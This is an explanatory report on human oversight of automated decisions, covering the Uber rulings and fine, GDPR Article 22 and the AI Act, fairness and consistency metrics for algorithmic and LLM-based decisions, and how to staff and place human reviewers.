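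In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these ideas to a real review team. Four drivers had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud after software using dozens of rules flagged them. Uber said that specialist staff then investigated each case under internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. On paper, this is a stronger arrangement than many benefits offices have. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the lower court had accepted it as "meaningful human intervention".

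The appeal judges were not persuaded in three of the drivers' cases. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's analysis, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The court also criticised Uber for not making clear the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. It concluded that their involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted by TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account, which made human involvement plausible.

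Uber insisted that its processes included meaningful human review. That may be true, since the ruling depended on what the company could show. A deployer with conscientious reviewers but no record of what they did could lose in the same way. In October 2023 the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not obeying the April ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

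Two further rulings on the same day, against Uber and its competitor Ola, concerned drivers' requests for information about automated decisions. The court found that Uber's pricing system significantly affected drivers "taken as a whole", because it applied to every ride and so determined what they could earn. So a series of small automated decisions can meet the Article 22 test even if no single one would. Ola had to provide meaningful information about its earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores", but the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises the limit because an algorithm can play a crucial role in a decision that a person formally takes, and notes that the Austrian authority had interpreted the same provision more widely in 2020.

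In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions made between 2018 and 2022 that, it found, no human had reviewed. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's system suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or removed them for low customer ratings. Temporary suspensions counted as significant because drivers could earn nothing through Uber while suspended. By the same logic, temporarily stopping childcare benefit would surely count too.

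Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent removals, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and there was still no final judicial decision in October, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities.

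### What the AI Act requires a reviewer to be able to do

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, some police and court work, and decisions to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim public benefits. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. A childcare benefits model like the Dutch one would very probably be covered.

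The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mainly addresses the provider, who must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
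- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

On automation bias, the Act requires only that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, so a provider could argue that a warning on the screen is enough. Experiments are needed to establish whether knowing about the bias helps people resist it. Reviewers must also be able to override an output, but the Act does not specify when they should. Its strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for police and border control.

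Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that let the deployer interpret and use the output properly. They must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. A bank could then learn before buying a credit model that it makes more errors for, say, recent immigrants. But the article is about information for deployers, and a rejected applicant has no claim to these instructions. (A separate right to an explanation, in Article 86, is for affected people.)

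Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system on the Annex III list makes decisions about them or helps to make them. The official in an earlier example had two minutes per file and had to justify every departure from the score in writing. Those conditions would be hard to reconcile with "authority" and "support", but the Act sets no minimum time per case, so a court or regulator would have to draw that conclusion.

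### How the two rules differ

| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, whether or not the software is AI | High-risk AI systems, including those that only assist a person |
| Main duty falls on | The organisation responsible for the decision | The provider, with related duties for the deployer in Article 26 |
| Requires | An exception and safeguards | A system that people can effectively oversee |
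| Gives the affected person | Safeguards, normally including human intervention and a way to contest | No individual right |
| Applies from | May 2018 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Article 22 does not apply to a decision once a real reviewer is involved, which gives organisations a reason to overstate their reviewers' involvement. Article 14 still applies when a reviewer is added, because it covers systems that advise as well as those that decide. It does not prohibit solely automated decisions, however. A lender could satisfy it with software that refuses loans by itself while a trained employee monitors the results and can halt the process, but each refusal would still need an exception under Article 22.

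Some harmful systems fall outside the AI Act. Its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only executes rules written by people, so the Dutch rule that selected anyone receiving more than €20,000 a year would probably not count. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit and could apply if selection automatically led to a significant effect on the person.

### The delay to the AI Act

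The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It delayed the rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, and until 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

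Many systems will remain exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The law firm Cooley adds that a provider may keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design does not materially change. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. Cooley presents this as a new extension for the public sector, but the 2024 Act already set that date as the final deadline for older systems. A benefits office that buys a newly developed system in 2028 therefore cannot assume that it has until 2030.

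The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards providers would use to demonstrate compliance were not ready, and neither were many of the national bodies responsible for supervision and assessment. According to the regulation's preamble, applying the rules on time would have made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a reasonable argument for delaying Article 14, because "effectively overseen" is vague for an engineer who has no standard to follow. It is much less convincing for Article 26, because a bank does not need a technical standard to train its reviewers and let them overrule a score.

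The delay deprives people applying for jobs, loans or benefits of at least sixteen months of protection. It also gives providers a reason to bring products to market before the rules start, and it means more older systems may never have to comply. The preamble's claim that the changes do not reduce the level of protection is defensible for the protection people will eventually have, but not for someone whom a badly supervised system rejects in early 2027. Existing law, including Article 22 and the prohibitions on discrimination, still applies in the meantime.

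The same regulation softened a duty that already applied to providers and deployers of any AI system. They previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", and now they must take measures to support its development. The stricter requirement in Article 26 for reviewers of high-risk systems remains, but it too will apply only from the new dates.

The 2026 regulation could help expose discrimination by allowing more organisations to process data on ethnicity. They need this data to check whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, but the GDPR generally prohibits them from processing it. The 2024 Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, and the 2026 regulation extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, if the processing is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. Orrick notes that the exception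 does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

### Looser versions of Article 22

The European Commission's wider Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal from November 2025, would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also establish that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. At present, a lender that could reasonably employ loan officers may struggle to show that automation is "necessary". The proposal had not become law by 1 July 2026, when Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) reported that disagreement among member states had delayed a vote planned for 29 June.

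The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR as national law after leaving the EU, has already loosened the rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles. The general prohibition remains only for significant decisions that use special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin. When using other data, an organisation can fully automate these decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, but it still needs a lawful basis for using the data. It must also inform the people affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request.

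The UK Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which makes it clearer than the GDPR on this point. It also requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Under these rules, Uber's two-person reviews might well still not have counted as meaningful human involvement. But closing a driver's account would not have been unlawful just because it was automated, and the driver would have had to ask for a person to look at the case.

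## Measuring discrimination and unpredictability

Once the AI Act's delayed rules apply, a bank will have to let reviewers overrule its credit model. To tell whether this makes lending fairer, the bank will need measures of discrimination and a baseline to compare the results with. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues point out in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act warns against discriminatory impacts without specifying how to measure them, so the bank will have to choose its own measures.

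### Three comparisons

A figure for the final decisions means little by itself, because a safeguard's effect is the difference between results with and without it. An organisation needs to measure the decisions of people alone, the system alone, and people using the system, ideally on the same files. Comparing the joint decisions with the system's output shows what the reviewers contribute, and comparing them with people's unaided decisions shows whether introducing the system helped.

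Figures on the decisions people make without the system are the easiest to lose, because nobody decides without it once it is running, so they are best collected before launch. The Dutch tax administration could not have made these comparisons afterwards because the model's inputs and results were missing.

### The selection ratio

The simplest measure of discrimination is the selection ratio, one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by another's:

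selection ratio = (women selected ÷ women who applied) ÷ (men selected ÷ men who applied)

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for jobs, and a system selects 120 of the men (20%) and 56 of the women (14%). The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.14 ÷ 0.20, or 0.70. The table adds two teams of reviewers who change the system's list in different ways, and an invented figure for staff decisions before the system was introduced.

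| Who decides | Men selected (of 600) | Women selected (of 400) | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 120 | 72 | 0.90 |
| System alone | 120 | 56 | 0.70 |
| System, then reviewers who add 12 women | 120 | 68 | 0.85 |
| System, then reviewers who add 10 men and drop 8 women | 130 | 48 | 0.55 |

Both teams would count as human oversight, but one narrows the gap and the other widens it. Even the team that narrows it leaves women worse off than when staff decided alone, which readers can see only by comparing the results with the top row.

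### The four-fifths rule

US enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, under a federal regulation that *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reproduces. The system in the example fails this test with a ratio of 0.70, and would have needed to select 64 women to pass.

The four-fifths rule is only a first check. US law makes employers liable for a disparity that is unjustified or avoidable, and an employer can defend a low ratio by showing its selection test is valid. According to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), software vendors nevertheless build the four-fifths threshold into their products as a constraint. A 2025 US executive order also put the legal theory behind the rule under scrutiny.

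The ratio is also unstable when numbers are small. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.60, but selecting one more woman raises it to 0.80. The regulation therefore allows for evidence from a longer period in such cases. The result also depends on whether one compares selection rates or rejection rates. The system in the example rejects 80% of men and 86% of women, and dividing those rates gives 0.93, which looks harmless.

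Pooling results across jobs can also hide disparities. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined about 4.2 million real applications processed by one vendor, pymetrics, whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

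### Comparable candidates

A low ratio may have an innocent explanation if the groups differ in relevant qualifications. Conditional demographic parity means equal selection rates among candidates who match on legitimate factors. The measure is the same ratio, calculated only for them:

ratio among comparable candidates = selection rate of women with qualification X ÷ selection rate of men with qualification X

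Suppose the job requires a licence that 480 of the men and 224 of the women hold, and the system selects only licence holders. Among licence holders, it then selects 25% of the men and 25% of the women, so the ratio of selection rates is 1, although the overall ratio is still 0.70.

Matching applicants on whether they hold a licence clears the system of discrimination only if the job requires that licence. The Dutch rule that selected everyone receiving more than €20,000 in benefits would look fair in a comparison of parents above that amount, because it selected all of them. Whoever chooses the matching factors can therefore make a disparity disappear, and should have to justify each factor.

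Researchers can also create comparable candidates by changing only the name in a file. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) did this with mortgage applications and found that, at each credit score, a language model approved applications with typically Black and typically White names at the same rate. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues had nine models choose between pairs of equally qualified résumés. OpenAI's GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups, but several others picked White men least often, which an auditor testing only for bias against women and Black applicants would have missed.

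### Gaps in error rates

Selection rates do not show whether the decisions were right. For a system that flags people for a fraud check, the two kinds of mistake are:

false positive rate = people wrongly flagged ÷ all people who should not be flagged

false negative rate = people wrongly missed ÷ all people who should be flagged

The gap is one group's rate minus the other's. In a fraud check, a false positive harms the person being checked, but in hiring, where "positive" means selected, a false negative harms the applicant.

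Overall accuracy can hide very high error rates. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to help assess whether inmates will reoffend. Singh and Castillo report in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) that its classifications were right 71.5% of the time for people released in 2019. But it missed 84% of those who returned to prison, and its false negative rates differed by as much as 15 percentage points between groups. It was accurate overall mainly because it rated most people as low risk and most people do not reoffend.

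Calculating error rates requires knowing the true outcomes, which are often unavailable. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Arrest records are a poor measure of reoffending because police arrest some groups more often than others, so Singh and Castillo worked with justice department researchers to establish who had received and served a new prison sentence.

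### Why the measures conflict

A system usually cannot satisfy all these measures at once if the groups have different base rates, meaning that the thing it predicts is more common in one group than in another. Suppose a benefits model catches 80% of incorrect claims and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones, in both of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Incorrect claims | 500 | 100 |
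| Incorrect claims flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Correct claims flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Share of all families flagged | 45% | 17% |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 47% |

The error rates are the same for both groups, but families in group A are over two and a half times as likely to face a check, and most of the flagged families in group B have done nothing wrong. Flagging the same share of each group would mean missing more incorrect claims in group A or flagging more correct ones in group B. Even a perfect model would flag 50% of group A and 10% of group B.

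An organisation therefore has to decide which disparity matters most, preferably before it sees the results. Where a wrong accusation can ruin a family, as in the Dutch affair, there is a good case for prioritising the gap in false positive rates. An employer who cannot observe how rejected applicants would have performed may have to rely on selection ratios.

### Running the same case again

The most direct test for unpredictable decisions is to submit equivalent versions of a file and count how often the result changes:

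flip rate = comparisons in which the decision changes ÷ all comparisons

Language models often fail this test, even at "temperature 0", which is meant to make them give their most likely answer every time. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), one case run at this setting produced the same answer in nine of ten runs. Six days later, the researchers ran it three more times and got the opposite answer each time, a change they would have missed if they had only repeated the test within one afternoon.

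Rewording a prompt usually changes a model's advice more than repeating it does. Zhang, Cui and colleagues, in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), asked models for advice on medical, financial, career and legal choices, describing the same odds as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. In a test of three models, repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation in 7.1% of comparisons, and switching the description changed it in 34.3%. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". Across the seven models in the main experiment, a "yes" became a "no" or the reverse in only 0.63% of cases. Stating both probabilities in every prompt reduced changes between the two descriptions to 6.7%, so a standard input form may improve consistency more than a better model would.

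*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested how models compare job candidates when their résumés are rewritten without changing the qualifications. The rewriting changed which of two candidates came out ahead in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model, including changes to or from a tie. These were small open models, much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. A simple keyword matcher changed its result in only 4% of comparisons, but it ranked the stronger candidate higher only 49% of the time, so a low rate of changes means little without a check on accuracy.

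### Disagreement between equally accurate models

Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for particular people. This is called predictive multiplicity. One model may reject a loan applicant whom another, equally accurate model would approve. The result can depend on something as trivial as the random number used to start training, as *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) shows for medical predictions.

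For any one person, the measure is:

agreement = pairs of models that give the same result ÷ all pairs of models

If seven of ten models refuse a loan and three approve it, 24 of the 45 pairs of models agree, or 53%. Singh and Castillo built 78 similarly accurate models from the Catalan prison data and found average agreement of 91%. Nearly 70% of people got the same classification from all 78. The classification of the other 30% or so depended on which model the authorities adopted. Most of these people were close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. This gives inmates the benefit of the doubt but misses more people who go on to reoffend.

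In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three off-the-shelf language models reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés, although nobody had established that the models were equally accurate.

Complete agreement can also harm applicants, because if many employers use the same model, someone it misjudges has few other employers to turn to. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected by chance.

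### Accuracy on unusual cases

A system that is right 95% of the time could be wrong about every member of an unusual 5%. It therefore helps to assemble a set of unusual cases with known answers and report accuracy on them separately:

accuracy on unusual cases = unusual cases decided correctly ÷ all unusual cases tested

In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Simpson, Kozak and Doake tested language models on eligibility rules with exceptions to exceptions. On one set of rules, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly in March 2026. The researchers ran the seven failures ten more times each and got no correct answers, so the model was consistently wrong on those cases. Every error denied someone who qualified. By April most of the failures had disappeared, with no announced change of version. This improvement helps applicants, but it also means that the March results were no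 longer a reliable guide to the model's decisions. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rule-based alternative, though they have published their test cases.

Closely matched candidates are also harder to rank correctly. Castleman and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 82% to 93% of pairs when one résumé had a single extra qualification, and in 98% or 99% when it had three. In most of the other pairs the models declined to choose, which is much safer than picking the worse candidate if a person then reviews the pair.

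### How consistent people are

These figures look less bad when compared with results from people tested in the same way. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues use the word "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments that should be identical. Noise differs from bias, which pushes judgments in one direction.

Kahneman worked with an insurance company that had about 50 specialists price the same realistic cases, as he recalls in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). The measure of disagreement was the difference between two specialists' prices divided by their average, so quotes of €8,000 and €14,000 differ by about 55%. The median difference was also about 55% between underwriters, and 43% between staff who settle claims, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior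 executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%.

Judges vary widely too. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Partridge and Eldridge sent identical files to 50 US federal judges. In 16 of 20 representative cases, the judges were not unanimous on whether to imprison the defendant. In one case, sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years, though parole rules would have narrowed the difference in time served. Experience on the bench did not reduce the disagreement. Almost all the judges were severe in some cases and mild in others, so a court could not fix the problem by correcting a few outliers.

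That study measured only disagreement between judges. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) distinguishes this from a single judge's inconsistency over time, which adds further variation. In more recent data from real courts, the US research organisation TRAC found that in half of federal courthouses the judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more, although some of that may reflect differences between their cases.

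The 55% difference in insurance prices and the 7% flip rate measure different things on different tasks, so they don't show that machines are eight times as consistent as people. A fair comparison would have people and the system decide the same files, and decide some of them again weeks later. But the human results do show that a system can be quite erratic and still be more consistent than the staff it replaces. They also cast doubt on using past human decisions as the standard of correctness.

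### When data on protected traits are missing

All of the discrimination measures require the organisation to know who belongs to which group, and often it does not. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to guess it. They expect their results to understate the harm, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

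An organisation can estimate a trait such as ethnicity from names and addresses, but mistakes will place some people in the wrong group. Suppose someone guesses sex from first names in the example of 600 men and 400 women, and gets 10% of each group wrong at random. The measured ratio rises from 0.70 to about 0.76, although the system has not changed. Non-random mistakes could raise or lower the measured ratio. Such estimates may be good enough to reveal a large gap in a big group of applicants, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system fair or deciding anything about an individual.

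The AI Act widens permission to process data on ethnicity when checking for bias, so an employer with a legal basis can now ask applicants for it. Applicants may still decline to answer, and past applicants' records stay incomplete. Tests with invented applications that differ only in a name need no personal data. They can show whether the name changes a system's output, but not how the system's rules affect real applicants.

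## Placing a human reviewer in the decision

An organisation that has measured its system's errors can decide where to place a human reviewer who might catch them. The reviewer can check every case, only the cases in which the system reports low confidence, or only those that applicants appeal. A reviewer can also monitor the system as it runs and intervene when it seems to be going wrong, or examine its results in bulk. Each arrangement misses some errors, so many organisations will need more than one.

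Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify such arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, decisions take effect by default while a person monitors them and can intervene. For example, a benefits office has a human in the loop if an official must approve each refusal of a claim before it takes effect. It has a human on the loop if refusals go out at five o'clock unless an official stops them, which means they all go out if the official is ill.

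### Reviewing every case

A person who reads each file before the decision takes effect can correct mistakes that are visible in the file or that a phone call would clear up. But the Dutch parents lost their payments when the model selected them, so an official who later cleared a file could end the harm but not prevent it.

A reviewer who looks at one file at a time cannot see a disparity between groups. In the earlier hiring example, the system selected 56 of the 400 women but would have selected 80 at the men's rate. The reviewer cannot tell from the 344 rejected women's files which 24 make up the difference, and each rejection may look defensible by itself.

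### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

It is cheaper to send people only the cases in which the system is unsure. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure a model's uncertainty by its entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability of an outcome, such as repaying a loan. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%. A lender that set the threshold for H at 0.9 would send human reviewers every application with a predicted probability between about 32% and 68%.

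Calling in a person only when repeated runs disagree catches errors in close calls but misses confident errors. When the language model wrongly denied the same seven claims in every rerun, an office using this rule would have missed all seven errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) cautions against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases, since many have no mechanism for doing so. For a welfare system, it proposes detecting specific complications, such as income records that conflict with the declared income, and passing those files to a person. That check works even when the model is confident and wrong.

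A uniform threshold can also treat groups unequally. Lenders often have fewer and less complete records on under-represented groups, so a model's predictions for them tend to be less certain. Suppose 10% of long-settled applicants and 30% of recent immigrants fall into the uncertain band. The immigrants are then three times as likely to wait for a manual review and to have the decision depend on which loan officer handles it, even if they are just as likely to repay.

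Sargeant and colleagues analyse a version in which a lender's staff decide every application but see the model's prediction only when its confidence is high. They argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act, unless the lender shows that it is a proportionate way to reduce errors. That would be difficult because the lender has less discriminatory alternatives. It could correct the model's probabilities to match real outcomes within each group, or show staff every prediction and flag the uncertain ones in yellow. The argument seems at least as strong when software alone decides the high-confidence cases, because the procedures for high- and low-confidence cases then differ even more.

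A yellow flag may make a loan officer nervous enough to refuse a loan even when the model's prediction leans towards granting it, and applicants from under-represented groups will get more flags. Sargeant and colleagues consider flags legally safer than withholding predictions, but leave open whether flags improve decisions. Their two cases, on credit and reoffending, are hypothetical.

Being sent to a human reviewer can help or burden a person, depending on the decision. An applicant whom the model would have refused gets a second chance, while in a fraud check the review is itself the burden. An organisation that uses a threshold to refer cases should therefore record, for each group, how often cases go to a reviewer and what happens to them in review.

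### Monitoring, appeals and aggregate results

Someone who monitors decisions as they go out can notice a sudden failure, such as refusals jumping from 20% to 60% after a software update, and stop the system, but will usually miss a single wrong refusal among thousands. Attention also fades when errors are rare. The TechDispatch describes a countermeasure from X-ray security screening, where software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and tells staff at once whether they spotted them. A benefits office could do the same with invented files that contain known errors.

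Review on appeal involves the person affected by the decision, who knows the most about the case and may have a document that the original decision-maker lacked. It works only for errors that hurt someone who notices and has the means to complain, so it misses errors in the person's favour, such as a loan that should have been refused. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that this kind of review puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed. A low number of appeals is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that there were few errors or that the complaints form is hard to find.

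Group disparities show up in aggregate results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "real-time" oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and may retrain the model or reorganise the work. It adds a "compliance" layer, in which someone enforces legal and contractual duties. The paper gives monitoring fairness between groups as an example of systemic oversight. If the system wrongly rejects a woman in March, a systemic correction in June does not help her unless somebody reopens the March applications.

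### What a reviewer needs

Article 14 of the AI Act lists things a reviewer must be able to do, but does not define when oversight is effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a definition. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The reviewer can really change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives no causal power, and neither does an objection that nobody reads.
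- **Epistemic access.** The reviewer knows enough about the case, the system and the possible interventions to see what to do and when.
- **Self-control.** The reviewer can choose a course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull task may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions.** The reviewer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could use the same powers to push down applicants of colour.

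The Dutch officials had some causal power because they could approve an application. They lacked epistemic access because they did not know why they had been given the file. Their organisation's savings target also worked against fitting intentions.

A formal right to override may also have little effect in practice. According to the TechDispatch, Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Sterz and colleagues point out that requiring a report after every override can also discourage overrides, because a reviewer who cannot easily explain a doubt may let the result stand. They also warn against giving one person conflicting roles.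 A recruitment manager who must both invite the best candidates and correct unfairness may neglect to correct unfairness when that means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

The four conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight failed than for certifying that it will work. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the terms vague so that they fit different kinds of decision. "Sufficient" knowledge, for example, means enough to achieve the aim, and an organisation can hardly tell whether its reviewers have that until it has checked how many errors they catch.

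The European Data Protection Supervisor adopts the four conditions with two changes. It presents them as necessary but does not claim that they are sufficient. It also replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate, which overlaps with causal power and leaves out tiredness and boredom. Still, this second change suits the report's main message that employers must create the conditions. The report asks employers to give reviewers enough time, show them examples of the system's failures during training, and make sure nobody fears punishment for an override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot keep out people with bad intentions, but that a motivating job may make good intentions more likely.

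Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways a person can achieve this: taking over when the system fails, identifying and correcting its errors, or working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. An organisation should decide which of these it expects. A lender may need only the first when a server breaks down, but if it advertises human review as a protection against unfair refusals, it is promising at least the second.

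### Twenty-five reviewers or five

Dividing reviewers' total working time by the number of cases shows whether a plan for human review is realistic. Suppose a benefits office handles 2,000 cases a day and a proper review takes six minutes. Reviewing every case would take 200 hours, which is a day's work for 25 people on eight-hour shifts. If the office employs only five, they would have 72 seconds per case, even without breaks. With six productive hours a day, the office would need 34 people, and five would have 54 seconds per case.

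If the five reviewers spend six minutes on each case, they finish 400 cases a day and leave 1,600 unreviewed. With a human in the loop, those cases wait for review, and the backlog reaches 8,000 after one working week. Clearing it would take the team another 20 working days, even if no new cases arrived. If the human is on the loop instead, the 1,600 decisions take effect without anyone reading them.

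The table compares the options, assuming that 100 of the day's 2,000 decisions are wrong and that 60 of those errors are among the 400 cases where the system's confidence is lowest.

| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Time per case | Wrong decisions that reach a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 reviewers, every case | 2,000 | 6 minutes | 100 |
| 5 reviewers, every case | 2,000 | 72 seconds | 100 |
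| 5 reviewers, random cases | 400 | 6 minutes | About 20 |
| 5 reviewers, least certain cases | 400 | 6 minutes | 60 |

Reviewers will not recognise every wrong decision they see. If they recognise half of them when spending six minutes on each case, the team corrects about 10 errors a day by reviewing random cases and 30 by reviewing the least certain ones. To correct 30 by skimming every case, they would have to recognise 30% of the errors with only 72 seconds per case. Wrongly changing just 2% of the 1,900 correct decisions would also create 38 new errors, compared with about seven if they wrongly changed 2% of the 340 correct decisions in the least certain group.

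Reviewing the least certain cases looks best on these invented figures, but it misses 40 errors that the system made with high confidence. The office could use 50 of its 400 reviews for randomly chosen cases, which would show over time what kinds of errors the system makes with high confidence. The TechDispatch recommends samples that represent different groups, with extra scrutiny where risk is high or confidence is low. It acknowledges that sampling usually finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and that it does not help people outside the sample.

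For critical decisions, the same report suggests a second reviewer, who either checks the first reviewer's decision or judges the case independently. If every case had a second reviewer, the office would need up to 50 people instead of 25. Uber's experience in Amsterdam shows that the office would still need evidence of what each reviewer did.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green draws on 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. The documents rarely cited evidence that people could do what the rules required, and Green concluded from the research available in 2021 that they mostly could not.

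If so, an oversight rule gives false reassurance. An agency should improve or stop using a model that is too unreliable to run alone, but the rule lets the agency keep using it by adding a reviewer. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted an algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then described it as a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call this kind of reassurance *humanwashing*, which is also the title of their paper. They advise anyone who hears "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

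Green finds similar reasoning in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court judgment. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

Oversight rules can also shift blame to the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the software vendors more responsible, because they chose to put such a system into use. The definition by Sterz and colleagues supports this view, because under it people are morally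 responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer with 72 seconds per file often lacks epistemic access, and whoever set the staffing level should be held responsible for that.

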